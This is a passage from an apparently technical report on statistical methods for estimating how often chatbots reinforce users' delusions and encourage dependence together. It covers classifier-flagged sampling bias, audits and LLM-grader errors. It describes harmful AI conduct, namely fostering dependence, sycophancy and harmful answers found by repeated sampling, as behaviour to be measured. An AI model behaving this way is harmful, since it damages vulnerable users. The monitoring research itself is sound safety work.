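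The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary repeated sampling to get matching results. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Answers this rare matter because a single test can miss them. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

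These probabilities apply to chosen prompts, not to a company's traffic, and small changes in wording can alter them greatly. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a harmless-looking rewrite raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. The rate in deployment therefore depends on how often users write each version, and estimating that requires real traffic.

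Other methods have the same limitation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate text only from the original model, but stop at intervals to copy unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour and drop some of the others. The same answers can still provide an unbiased estimate if the researchers later redefine the behaviour, whereas samples from an altered model may not. That would be useful for pairs, since answers from a model altered to reinforce delusions might contain too few examples of encouraged dependence. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct an artificial distribution of prompts and state that their results do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

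An investigator could combine the two approaches by drawing real conversations from the logs and estimating the probability that the model's next reply in each would show both behaviours. Averaging these probabilities using the design weights would give an expected joint rate per turn. The method of Angell and colleagues requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single replies. Extending it to whole conversations would require a simulated user to respond to each new reply.

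Generating more replies would help most if ordinary conversations occasionally produced a joint case by chance. If joint cases instead come mainly from a few unusual conversations, the investigator still has to find those conversations in the logs, and a thousand new replies to an ordinary recipe request would add almost nothing.

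## Samples made of what a classifier flags

Many AI companies run classifiers over their traffic to catch harmful conversations, and have people or larger models review what the classifiers flag. Flagged conversations are usually the easiest data to obtain, because the classifier has already found them, reviewers may have labelled them, and the company may store them for longer than other logs. Reviewing only these conversations is called classifier-triggered sampling. A conversation that the classifier does not flag has no chance of being selected, unlike in score-weighted sampling, so weighting cannot correct for its absence.

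A flagged set may contain hundreds of joint cases when a uniform sample of the same size contains none. However, it can make the two behaviours look much more or much less associated than they are.

### Berkson's bias

Berkson (1946) described this problem in medical records in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Two diseases that are independent in the general population can appear associated among hospital patients if both affect the chance of admission. His example was diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder. Snoep, Morabia and colleagues (2014) revisit it in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy*.

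The effect can be very large in flagged chat logs. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, the chatbot reinforces a delusion in 1% and encourages dependence in 1%, and the two behaviours occur independently. Suppose a classifier flags every conversation with either behaviour, along with 0.1% of the rest.

| | All traffic | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Both behaviours | 100 | 100 |
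| Reinforces a delusion only | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Encourages dependence only | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Neither | 980,100 | 980 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 0.001 |
| Lift | 1 | 0.02 |

Across all traffic, the chatbot encourages dependence in 1% of conversations, whether or not it also reinforces a delusion. Among flagged conversations, it encourages dependence in 1% of those where it reinforces a delusion and in 91% of those where it doesn't (9,900 of 10,880). Someone who saw only the flagged conversations might conclude that reinforcing a delusion almost prevents the chatbot from encouraging dependence.

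The 91% arises because a flagged conversation without a reinforced delusion was usually flagged for something else, most often encouragement of dependence. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) describes the extreme case, in which two factors are the only causes of selection and any selected case that lacks one must have the other. A classifier that never flagged a harmless conversation would therefore give an odds ratio of 0, however strongly the behaviours were associated. Collecting more flagged conversations would not reduce this error.

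Snoep and colleagues judge that Berkson's bias has probably had little effect on epidemiological findings. The bias is likely to be worse in flagged chat logs than in hospital records, because a safety classifier is built to pick out the behaviours being compared, whereas people go to hospital for many reasons unrelated to the two diseases in a given study.

### The selection formula

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let N11 be the number of conversations with both behaviours, N10 and N01 the numbers with only the first or only the second, and N00 the number with neither. Let s11, s10, s01 and s00 be the probabilities that a conversation in each cell enters the sample. The sample then contains, on average, N11 × s11 joint cases, and likewise for the other cells, so

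observed odds ratio = (N11 × s11 × N00 × s00) ÷ (N10 × s10 × N01 × s01)

The four N's make up the true odds ratio, which leaves

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s11 × s00) ÷ (s10 × s01)

In the example, the selection factor is (1 × 0.001) ÷ (1 × 1), or 0.001. In the version with 500 joint cases, the true odds ratio is 5.4, but the odds ratio in the flagged set would be 0.0054. The flagged set would show a positive association only if the true odds ratio exceeded 1,000.

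Chin, Foxman and colleagues (2024) use the same formula for a closely related problem in *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations*. Researchers studying whether one respiratory virus makes infection with another less likely often test only people with symptoms. The factor equals 1, and the odds ratio is correct, if each virus multiplies the chance of symptoms by the same amount whether or not the other virus is present. For example, the chance of symptoms might be 1% with neither virus, 10% with one and 100% with both. A trigger that flags either behaviour cannot meet this condition, because one behaviour alone makes a flag nearly certain and the second can barely raise the chance further.

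The distortion reverses if the system mainly flags conversations that contain both behaviours. Suppose the company adds two risk scores and flags conversations whose total exceeds a threshold. One behaviour alone rarely raises the total enough, but both together usually do. If the system flags 90% of joint cases, 1% of conversations with a single behaviour and 0.1% of the rest, the flagged set contains 90 joint cases, 99 conversations of each single-behaviour type and 980 with neither. The observed odds ratio is (90 × 980) ÷ (99 × 99), or about 9, even though the behaviours are independent in the full traffic.

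A flagged set with many joint cases therefore has two possible explanations. The behaviours may occur together more often than chance predicts, or the trigger may be especially likely to fire when both are present. Chin and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for viruses, where an excess of double infections among people with symptoms may mean that the viruses tend to infect the same people, or that together they are more likely to cause symptoms. The flagged data alone cannot show which explanation is right. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, note that selection bias is hard to detect in any kind of study, including a randomised experiment.

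The same bias remains if an investigator looks only at conversations with a reinforced delusion and asks whether the severe ones are more likely to encourage dependence. Chin and colleagues show this for the equivalent design for viruses, which compares the amount of one virus in people with and without the other. Suppose the trigger catches 90% of severe delusion cases regardless of dependence, but catches 90% of mild cases with dependence and only 30% of those without it. The selection factor is then (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9), or one third, so dependence would seem to go with milder delusions even if severity and dependence were unrelated.

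### Either flag or both flags

A company with one classifier for each behaviour can review a conversation when either classifier flags it or only when both do. Suppose each classifier flags 90% of the conversations that contain its behaviour, a recall close to that of the screening model Sharma and colleagues used. If the classifiers miss cases independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the conversations that contain both behaviours, so reviewing whatever either one flags catches 99% of them. Reviewing only what both flag catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

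The both-flags trigger is far cheaper. If each classifier also wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations without its behaviour, and these errors are independent too, the comparison for the 1,000,000 conversations is:

| | Either flag | Both flags |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations to review | 19,900 | 100 |
| Joint cases among them | 99 | 81 |
| Joint cases missed | 1 | 19 |

Reviewing another 19,800 conversations, those that exactly one classifier flagged, would add only 18 joint cases. An investigator who just wants examples to read is therefore better off reviewing only the conversations that both classifiers flagged. That approach misses 19 joint cases, which matters when estimating a joint rate. Because 18 of them are in the group that exactly one classifier flagged, the investigator could review a random tenth of that group, about 2,000 conversations, and give each one a weight of 10.

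The assumption of independent misses is doubtful, because both classifiers may fail on the same conversations, for instance when the text is in a language they handle badly or the harmful passage is part of a role-play. Language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation was higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. Two classifiers that a company builds from one of its own models will therefore probably miss some of the same conversations.

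If ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' misses, the share of joint cases that both miss is

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With ρ at 0.21, the share of joint cases that both classifiers miss rises from 1% to 2.9%. The either-flag trigger catches 97.1% of joint cases instead of 99%, and the both-flags trigger catches 82.9% instead of 81%. If the classifiers always miss the same cases, both triggers catch 90%. Correlated misses therefore lower the either-flag trigger's recall and slightly raise the both-flags trigger's, but neither effect is large when each classifier has a recall of 90%.

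Correlated false alarms matter much more. If each classifier responds only to its own behaviour and all errors are independent, selecting conversations that both classifiers flag has a selection factor of exactly 1, because the chance of selection in each cell is the product of the two classifiers' separate chances of flagging. In the example, the reviewed set would contain 81 joint cases, about 9 conversations with each behaviour alone and 1 with neither, which gives an odds ratio of about 1. But if a tenth of each classifier's false alarms on harmless conversations coincide with the other's, perhaps because both react to emotional language, the "neither" cell grows from 1 to 98 and the odds ratio rises to about 100.

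### Auditing what the classifier did not flag

The most direct fix is to also review a random sample of the unflagged traffic, which makes the flagged set one stratum of a stratified sample. If the investigator reviews all flagged conversations and 1% of the unflagged ones, each unflagged conversation reviewed has a weight of 100.

Part of the correction needs no audit. When both behaviours are rare, almost all unflagged conversations contain neither, so the "neither" cell is roughly the total traffic minus the confirmed cases. With the either-flag trigger described above, the investigator would confirm 99 joint cases and about 8,910 conversations of each single-behaviour type. Subtracting these from 1,000,000 leaves about 982,000 and gives an odds ratio of 1.22, already close to the true value of 1. An outside researcher who receives flagged conversations without the traffic total cannot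 make this correction.

The odds ratio is still slightly too high because the classifiers missed some cases. If a trigger missed half of every kind of case, the joint rate and both marginal rates would halve. The product of the marginal rates would fall to a quarter of its value, so the lift (the joint rate divided by that product) would double. Poor recall can therefore make independent behaviours appear associated even when the trigger misses every kind of case at the same rate.

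An audit corrects this by estimating how many cases are among the 980,000 unflagged conversations. In the example, these conversations contain about 990 cases of each behaviour and 1 joint case. The next table compares audits of different sizes. Its last column gives the largest number of missed joint cases compatible, at 95% confidence, with the audit finding none.

| Share of unflagged traffic audited | Labels | Standard error of each marginal rate | Missed joint cases that remain possible |
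|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 980 | 9.9% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 9,800 | 3.1% | 300 |
| 10% | 98,000 | 0.9% | 28 |
| 26% | 254,000 | 0.5% | 10 |

A 1% audit of the unflagged traffic estimates the marginal rates efficiently. The audit and the flagged conversations together require about 30,000 labels, while a uniform sample would need about 100,000 for the same precision. But the audit gives weak direct evidence about missed joint cases. The flagged set contains 99, and if the audit finds no more, the unflagged traffic could still contain as many as 300 more. The investigator would have to label a quarter of the unflagged traffic to show that the trigger missed no more than about a tenth of the joint cases.

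The rarer the pair, the more turns an investigator has to audit. With the GPT-5.4 rates and a lift of 100 (one joint turn in about 600,000), it would take about 18 million audited turns to show that missed joint turns amount to less than a tenth of the joint rate. Auditing conversations that score just below the threshold more heavily than the rest could reduce the number of labels needed, but only if the missed cases have such scores.

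Chin and colleagues suggest that researchers could test people regardless of symptoms, record who had symptoms, and use the results to estimate the four selection probabilities, which could then be used to correct studies of patients. Similarly, a chatbot company could estimate its trigger's selection probabilities from one large audit and apply them to later flagged sets. It would have to repeat the audit after changing the classifier, and probably after changing the chatbot, since a new model may phrase the same harmful message differently.

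Where no audit is possible, the investigator can try a range of plausible selection probabilities. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, did this for 240 people with chronic lung disease who were hospitalised with COVID-19. They compared deaths among users of two types of inhaler and found an odds ratio of 1.07 before adjusting for other differences between the groups. They knew how many people with severe COVID-19 had died without reaching hospital but not how many had recovered, so they recalculated the odds ratio under four assumptions about the death rate outside hospital. The corrected odds ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.28, and all four results were compatible with no difference between the inhalers.

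Suppose the investigator knows that the either-flag trigger catches 90% of conversations with only one of the behaviours, but does not know its recall for joint cases. If that recall is between 90% and 100%, the true odds ratio behind the observed 1.22 is between 0.99 and 1.10. If joint cases are unusual and the trigger catches only half of them, the true odds ratio is about 2. The trigger could miss joint cases in which the chatbot encouraged dependence in terms of the delusion itself, for example by telling a user that only it could understand their discovery.

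### Selecting on one behaviour

The second repair is to let only one of the two behaviours affect selection. Medical researchers do this in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease (the cases) with people who do not (the controls). A person's chance of entering the study depends on the disease but not on the suspected cause.

Suppose an investigator samples a share f of all conversations with a reinforced delusion and a share g of all conversations without one. Then s11 and s10 both equal f, s01 and s00 both equal g, and the selection factor is (f × g) ÷ (f × g) = 1. The odds ratio in the sample is therefore correct on average, whatever f and g are.

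We can check this with the version of the example that has 500 joint cases, an odds ratio of 5.4 and a lift of 5. The investigator takes all 10,000 conversations with a reinforced delusion and draws another 10,000 at random from the remaining 990,000. Dependence is encouraged in 500 of the first group and about 96 of the second, so the odds ratio is still (500 × 9,904) ÷ (9,500 × 96), or 5.4. The lift calculated directly from the sample would be only 1.7, because half of the sampled conversations contain a reinforced delusion, compared with 1% of all traffic.

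This works only if the classifier that finds the cases is equally likely to catch a reinforced delusion with or without encouragement of dependence. If it catches 95% of the cases with encouragement and 60% of those without, perhaps because it responds to intimate language, the estimated odds ratio will be about 1.6 times its true value. Since no classifier can catch more than 100% of cases, one that catches at least 60% of the delusion-only cases can inflate the odds ratio by a factor of at most 1.67, and a large association would remain after correcting for that.

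The controls must also be representative of conversations without a reinforced delusion. Hernán and colleagues give an example of unrepresentative controls. Researchers studying whether oestrogen treatment causes heart attacks choose their controls disproportionately from women with hip fractures. Oestrogen protects against hip fractures, so these women are less likely than average to be taking it. The heart attack patients then appear to use oestrogen unusually often, even if it has no effect on the heart.

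A company might be tempted to make the same mistake with chat logs, because it may already have labelled conversations from another safety classifier, such as one for self-harm. If the odds of encouraging dependence were five times as high in those conversations as in ordinary ones, using them as controls would reduce an odds ratio of 5.4 to about 1.1. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* concludes that researchers can avoid the bias by choosing cases and controls from the community instead of from hospitals. For chat logs, the equivalent is to draw the controls at random from ordinary traffic.

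A variant of the design gives the lift directly. *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies* describes studies that compare cases with a sample of the whole population, including people who have the disease. For a chatbot, the investigator would calculate lift by dividing the share of delusion cases that also encourage dependence by the share of all traffic that encourages dependence.

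OpenAI could compare such a sample with data it already has. In its uniform sample, GPT-5.4 encouraged dependence in 0.0321% of turns. If a classifier supplied about 610 confirmed turns with reinforced delusions, we would expect 0.2 of them to encourage dependence if the two behaviours were independent, so finding two would be statistically significant. The comparison would have 80% power to detect a lift of 15.3. Finding the 610 turns would mean running the classifier over about 12 million turns, or more if it missed some, but people or larger models would only have to label the turns it flagged. A uniform sample with the same power would need labels for all 12 million.

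Neither design gives the joint rate without outside information. The investigator chooses the ratio of cases to controls, so it does not show how common cases are in the traffic. *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* explains that researchers can recover absolute risks only if they know what fraction of the potential controls they sampled, which they generally do not. A company sampling its own logs would know that fraction. An outside researcher who received the two groups of conversations would have to get the marginal rate of reinforced delusions from elsewhere and multiply it by the share of delusion cases that also encourage dependence.

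Any percentage error in the marginal rate produces the same percentage error in the joint rate. *Testing for Sufficient-Cause Interactions in Case-Control Studies of Non-Rare Diseases* found that an outside estimate from about 1,000 people was good enough for its purpose, but a sample that small would not work for rare chatbot behaviours, because 1,000 GPT-5.4 turns would contain, on average, 0.05 turns with a reinforced delusion.

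### OpenAI's test of prompts chosen for past failures

OpenAI has compared selected data with uniformly sampled data, although for a different purpose. Its system cards, which describe the safety testing of new models, include results on "Challenging Prompts". These are prompts from real traffic that previously led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used the results to predict whether each type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a new model's release. They compared these predictions with those they made from uniformly sampled traffic.

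The comparison covered nine types of disallowed content across three model updates, for a total of 27 changes. The table shows how many of these changes each method predicted in the right direction.

| Change in the live rate | Uniform traffic | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

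Uniform traffic did much better for the larger changes, which a developer most needs to foresee. In one case, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1, while the rate in live traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns. One plausible reason is that prompts chosen for past failures cover only some of the situations where a new model might fail.

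The gap between 92% and 54% comes from few cases. Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. Neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt there, so the method predicted no change. Without those three cases, the score is 9 of 10 for uniform traffic and 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

The study also tested only whether the two methods could forecast single rates, not how often two behaviours appear together. Its nine types of content did not include reinforced delusions or encouraged dependence. The results are evidence that data selected for failures can mislead about overall traffic, but they do not provide an estimate of how far a flagged set would distort a lift.

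### When flagged conversations are the right data

Some questions do not require a representative sample. One confirmed case is enough to show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion and encourage dependence in the same reply. In the 1% example, an investigator would find 81 joint cases by reviewing 100 conversations flagged for both behaviours, but would need to label 10,000 uniformly sampled conversations to find one.

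Flagged examples can also help show how the combination arises. An investigator can read them for recurring patterns, then test an explanation by replacing a delusional reply with a corrected one and letting the chatbot continue. If the chatbot then encourages dependence less often, the delusional reply probably contributed to it. This result would hold for the kind of conversation that the classifier flags, but might not hold for the cases it misses. Randomly choosing which conversations to correct would not solve this problem because, as Bareinboim and Pearl point out, randomisation does not remove selection bias.

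Samples of flagged conversations can also reveal a change sooner. If an update doubled the joint rate in the example, the number of joint cases from the both-flags trigger would rise from about 81 to 162 per million conversations, far more than chance would produce. In a uniform sample of 50,000, it would rise from about 5 to 10, which could easily be chance. A company could therefore start investigating earlier, although it would have to check that the update had not simply made the behaviours easier for the classifiers to recognise.

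Flagged conversations can provide evidence of a positive association without an audit, if the company knows its total traffic and has marginal rates from a uniform sample. The confirmed joint cases are a minimum, because any that the trigger missed would only add to them. Suppose a trigger running over 100 million GPT-5.4 turns led to 20 confirmed joint turns. If the behaviours were independent, there would be about 1.7 on average, so the lift would be at least 12. If both marginal rates were at the top of their 95% ranges, the expected number would be 2.6 and the lift would still be at least 7.6. Finding only one or two joint turns would not show that the behaviours are independent, because the classifiers might have missed most of the cases.

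## Labelling errors that create or hide joint cases

Most of the calculations so far assume that the grader labels every conversation correctly. When behaviours are rare, even a very accurate grader can produce more false cases than real ones. Counts of joint cases are especially vulnerable, because a single misreading can lead the grader to label a harmless conversation as showing both behaviours. A better sampling design doesn't solve this, since a false joint case carries the same weight as a real one.

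### Correcting the rate of one behaviour

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly marks 0.1% of the others. Among 1,000,000 conversations, it will mark 1,000 real cases and 999 false ones, so about half of its positives are false. Dobi and colleagues use these rates to explain why Pinterest watches false positives at least as closely as missed cases. If the grader also missed a tenth of the real cases, the measured rate would fall only from 0.20% to 0.19%.

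Let r be the grader's recall (the share of real cases it catches) and f its false positive rate. Then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

With r at 90% and f at 0.1%, the formula corrects a measured rate of 0.19% to 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and requires that r and f differ. If they are equal, the grader marks harmless conversations as often as harmful ones, so its labels carry no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when r and f are close.

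The correction also depends on whose labels are treated as correct. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied it to a language model's labels for Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The estimated share of promotional posts fell from 23.9% to 15.0%. The estimated share of educational posts fell from 23.3% to 19.5% with the researchers' final reference labels, but it would have been 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with the other's.

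For very rare behaviours, the main obstacle is measuring f, the false positive rate. OpenAI's grader marked 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns as reinforcing delusions. Suppose people checked 10,000 harmless turns and the grader had marked none of them. At 95% confidence, f could still be as high as 0.03%, nearly six times the measured rate, so the check could not rule out that every marked turn was a false positive. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, which here is one false positive in about 190,000 turns.

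The correction also needs some positives. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic judge that checks AI agents handling transactions. In one part of the study the judge reported no defects, so no adjustment of its output could recover the true rate. An investigator whose grader finds no joint cases has the same problem.

### Independent and shared errors

Now suppose the chatbot reinforces a delusion in 0.1% of conversations and encourages dependence in 0.1%, independently, so that both occur in one conversation per million. The grader catches every case and has a false positive rate of 0.1% for each behaviour. If its errors are independent, it will label about four conversations per million as joint cases. One is real, two combine a real behaviour with a false label, and one has two false labels.

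These false cases do not create an association. The measured marginal rates have doubled to 0.2%, so we would expect four joint cases per million by chance, and the lift is still 1. If the behaviours really are associated, independent errors make the association look weaker:

measured lift − 1 ≈ (true lift − 1) × precision for A × precision for B

Precision is the share of measured positives that are real. With a precision of 50% for each behaviour, a true lift of 10 would be measured as 3.25. Missed cases do not change the lift if the grader misses the two behaviours independently.

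Errors that affect both labels can make two behaviours look associated when they are not. Suppose a user asks for a story in which an AI companion confirms a lonely character's delusion and tells the character to stop seeing friends. A grader that mistakes the story for a sincere exchange will mark both behaviours as present. If this happens ten times per million conversations and the grader is otherwise perfect, it will report 11 joint cases per million, of which 10 (91%) are false. The measured lift will be about 10.8, although the true lift is 1.

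Checking each behaviour separately would give little sign that the grader's precision for the pair is only 9%. Per million conversations, the grader marks 1,000 real cases and 10 false ones for each behaviour, a precision of 99%.

Even rarer shared errors would matter in OpenAI's sample of 700,000 turns, because a single turn with both reinforced delusion and encouraged dependence would be statistically significant. If the grader made an average of one shared error per 700,000 turns, 63% of such samples would contain at least one false joint turn. Keeping that chance below 5% would require fewer than one shared error per 14 million turns or so.

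### The error matrix for pairs

For a pair of behaviours, each conversation belongs to one of four true cells, and the grader puts it in one of four measured cells. Each column of the 4×4 matrix below gives the probability of each measured cell for conversations from one true cell, so the column adds up to 100%. The values are invented for illustration.

| Grader's label | Truly both | Truly delusion only | Truly dependence only | Truly neither |
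|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 85% | 1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| **Delusion only** | 5% | 89% | 0% | 0.05% |
| **Dependence only** | 5% | 0% | 89% | 0.05% |
| **Neither** | 5% | 10% | 10% | 99.899% |

We can apply this to the earlier example of 10 million conversations, with 100 joint cases, 9,900 cases of each behaviour alone and a lift of 10. The top row gives the number of conversations that the grader labels as joint cases:

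0.85 × 100 + 0.01 × 9,900 + 0.01 × 9,900 + 0.00001 × 9,980,100 ≈ 383

Only 85 of them are real, and the measured lift is 19. About 100 of the false cases are harmless conversations that the grader wrongly flagged for both behaviours, which happens with the probability in the top right corner. If the grader's errors on harmless conversations were independent, that probability would be 0.051% × 0.051%, or about 1 in 3.8 million, and there would be fewer than three such cases.

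In matrix form, the correction for pairs looks like the one for a single behaviour:

measured counts = M × true counts, so true counts = M⁻¹ × measured counts

The inverse M⁻¹ exists only if no column of M is a weighted sum of the others. This condition fails if the grader always marks both behaviours or neither. The two middle rows are then all zeros, and the measured counts are not enough to distinguish joint cases from single ones. If all errors are independent, each entry of M is the product of two single-behaviour probabilities, and the inverse exists whenever r differs from f for each behaviour.

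An inverse can be of little use if the matrix entries are not known precisely. If the top right entry were 0.001% but the investigator assumed it was zero, the corrected joint count would be 218 instead of 100. Estimating that entry to within about 20% would take roughly 25 observed errors, so people would have to check about 2.5 million harmless conversations.

Even when the matrix is known exactly, the corrected joint count can be negative in a small sample. In a uniform sample of 50,000 conversations, the grader would report 1.9 joint cases on average, of which about 1.5 would be false. In 43% of such samples it would report none or one, and the corrected count would then be negative.

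The error rates used in a correction must also apply to the conversations being measured. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the difference between two arms of an experiment, with 48 checked examples for each arm. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. More checked examples would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have depended on the grader making errors at the same rate in the checked examples as in the full data. Pinterest addresses this by drawing its validation items from the same probability sample as its measurements.

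### Evidence that errors are shared

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, shows how hard it is to interpret an association when one grader supplies both labels. The study collected 8,830 responses from eight of Google's Gemini models to prompts designed to elicit flattery or agreement. One of those models also judged the responses, scoring each for sycophancy and for untruthfulness, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. The two scores had a correlation of 0.40.

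This could mean that flattering responses contain more false statements, or that the judge scored them as less truthful because they were flattering. The judge gave both scores in the same call, and nobody checked the facts independently, so Keough treats the result as co-occurrence within one evaluator's judgements. The result also rests on a minority of responses, because 94% received the best possible score for truthfulness.

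Psychologists call this kind of spillover between ratings a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested whether grading each skill in a separate call reduces the effect when language models grade student essays on five skills. The study measured halo as the correlation remaining between a judge's scores after accounting for essay quality and the judge's overall severity. Separate calls reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges.

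Using a separate call for each criterion can make a grader less accurate. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models compare pairs of responses on five criteria, such as relevance and safety. Separate calls made almost no difference when the models gave only their verdicts, but lowered agreement with human preferences by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale when the models also had to explain their verdicts. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's result, because a grader's errors can become less correlated while its overall accuracy falls slightly.

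Grading both behaviours in a single call can also hide joint cases. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) found that when models list all the labels that apply to a text, they tend to give the most likely one first, with near certainty, and are less accurate on the second. A grader asked to list the harmful behaviours in a conversation might therefore report the delusion and leave out the dependence. Asking for a yes or no on each behaviour should reduce this risk.

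Neither change will help if the grader misunderstands the conversation. Two separate calls can both mistake the same story for a sincere exchange, and a second model may make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

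Building the second grader differently may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that outputs probabilities without writing text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. This held whether the language models graded one criterion per call or all criteria together.

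Human review has caught many false positives in chat logs like those an investigator would use. Moore and colleagues gave their grader a separate prompt for each behaviour, and two of the researchers read every message it had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages (85%) but only 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). An investigator can't multiply these figures to get the precision for messages marked as both, because errors for the two behaviours may be correlated. The researchers also revised their prompts many times to help the grader distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

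In a broader check of all 28 of their codes, the grader's precision depended on how they chose the messages. Majority votes by human reviewers confirmed 66% of the positives in a set drawn from messages the grader had flagged, but only 39% of those in a random set. The random set also showed that the grader missed 6 of 25 real cases. Validating only flagged messages would have revealed little about missed cases.

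People can also let one judgement influence another, which is known as a halo effect. On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found no convincing evidence that language models showed more halo than trained human raters. In Keough's study, human ratings of sycophancy and of failure to refuse correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the judge's ratings of the same 73 responses. The human result is weak evidence, because the panel consisted of Keough and four people from Keough's own circle. Even so, a reviewer who has just confirmed that an AI reinforced a delusion may be too ready to conclude that it also encouraged dependence.

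### A validation design

These results suggest combining separate grading calls with two kinds of human review. The investigator grades each behaviour in its own call, without showing the grader the other label. This reduces halo effects and prevents the grader from leaving out a second label, but it doesn't prevent misreadings shared by both calls. Grading a subsample both ways would show how much the joint count depends on this choice, and whether asking for explanations makes the labels worse.

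Second, people review every apparent joint case. In the example of 10 million conversations, they read 383 to find the 85 real joint cases. This measures the pair's precision directly, so nobody has to estimate the top right entry of the matrix from millions of harmless conversations. To limit halo, one person should judge the delusion and another the dependence, and neither should know what the grader or the other reviewer decided.

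The reviewers also need clear rules for fiction and enough of the conversation to apply them. Excluding all fiction would be a mistake, because one participant in the study by Moore and colleagues began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

Reviewing only the joint cases can make the lift estimate worse, because it removes false cases from the joint count but leaves most of the false cases in the marginal rates. In the example, the true lift is 10, and the estimate falls from 19, nearly twice the true value, to 4.3, less than half of it.

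Third, people review a random sample of the conversations with only one label, checking each for both behaviours. This corrects the marginal rates and finds joint cases where the grader missed one behaviour. The table shows the result if they review all of these conversations and make no mistakes.

| Labels used | Joint cases | Cases of each behaviour | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's labels only | 383 | 14,189 | 19 |
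| After review of apparent joint cases | 85 | 13,990 | 4.3 |
| After review of single-label cases too | 95 | 9,005 | 11.7 |
| True values | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |

The final lift is somewhat too high because the reviews recover 95% of the joint cases but only about 90% of the cases of each behaviour. Recall is higher for joint cases because the grader has two chances to notice something in them. Dividing the marginal counts by 90% and the joint count by 95% would correct the lift, but the investigator would need reliable estimates of both recall rates.

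Reviewing all 27,612 single-label conversations would be expensive. Reviewing a random tenth, and giving each conversation a weight of 10, would estimate the marginal rates well. But that tenth would contain only one missed joint case on average, and finding none would still be compatible with up to 30 missed joint cases across all the single-label conversations. Oversampling conversations that scored just below the cut-off for the other behaviour could help, as with unflagged traffic. A sample of 50,000 conversations would contain only about 140 with a single label, so people could read them all.

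If the original sample was stratified, the two weights multiply. Each low-risk conversation in the earlier design had a weight of 247.5, so if reviewers checked a tenth of the single-label cases in that stratum, each missed joint case they found would count as 2,475. They should therefore check all the single-label cases in the low-risk stratum, which numbered only 72 in that example. Pinterest takes a similar precaution. Before accepting an unusual rise as real, it sends the positives that most influence the estimate to experts.

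The investigator has to repeat the validation whenever the grader changes. Sunkavalli found that moving to a newer version of the same model shifted average essay scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. For four of the five version changes studied, regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect the change with high probability. For rare behaviours, the set of conversations regraded each time should include confirmed joint cases, single cases and convincing fiction, because 20 random conversations would probably contain none of them.

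None of these steps finds joint cases in which the grader missed both behaviours. The example has five such cases among almost 10 million conversations labelled as showing neither behaviour. Finding them would require a very large random audit of that group, or a new way to search for conversations that the grader tends to misread.

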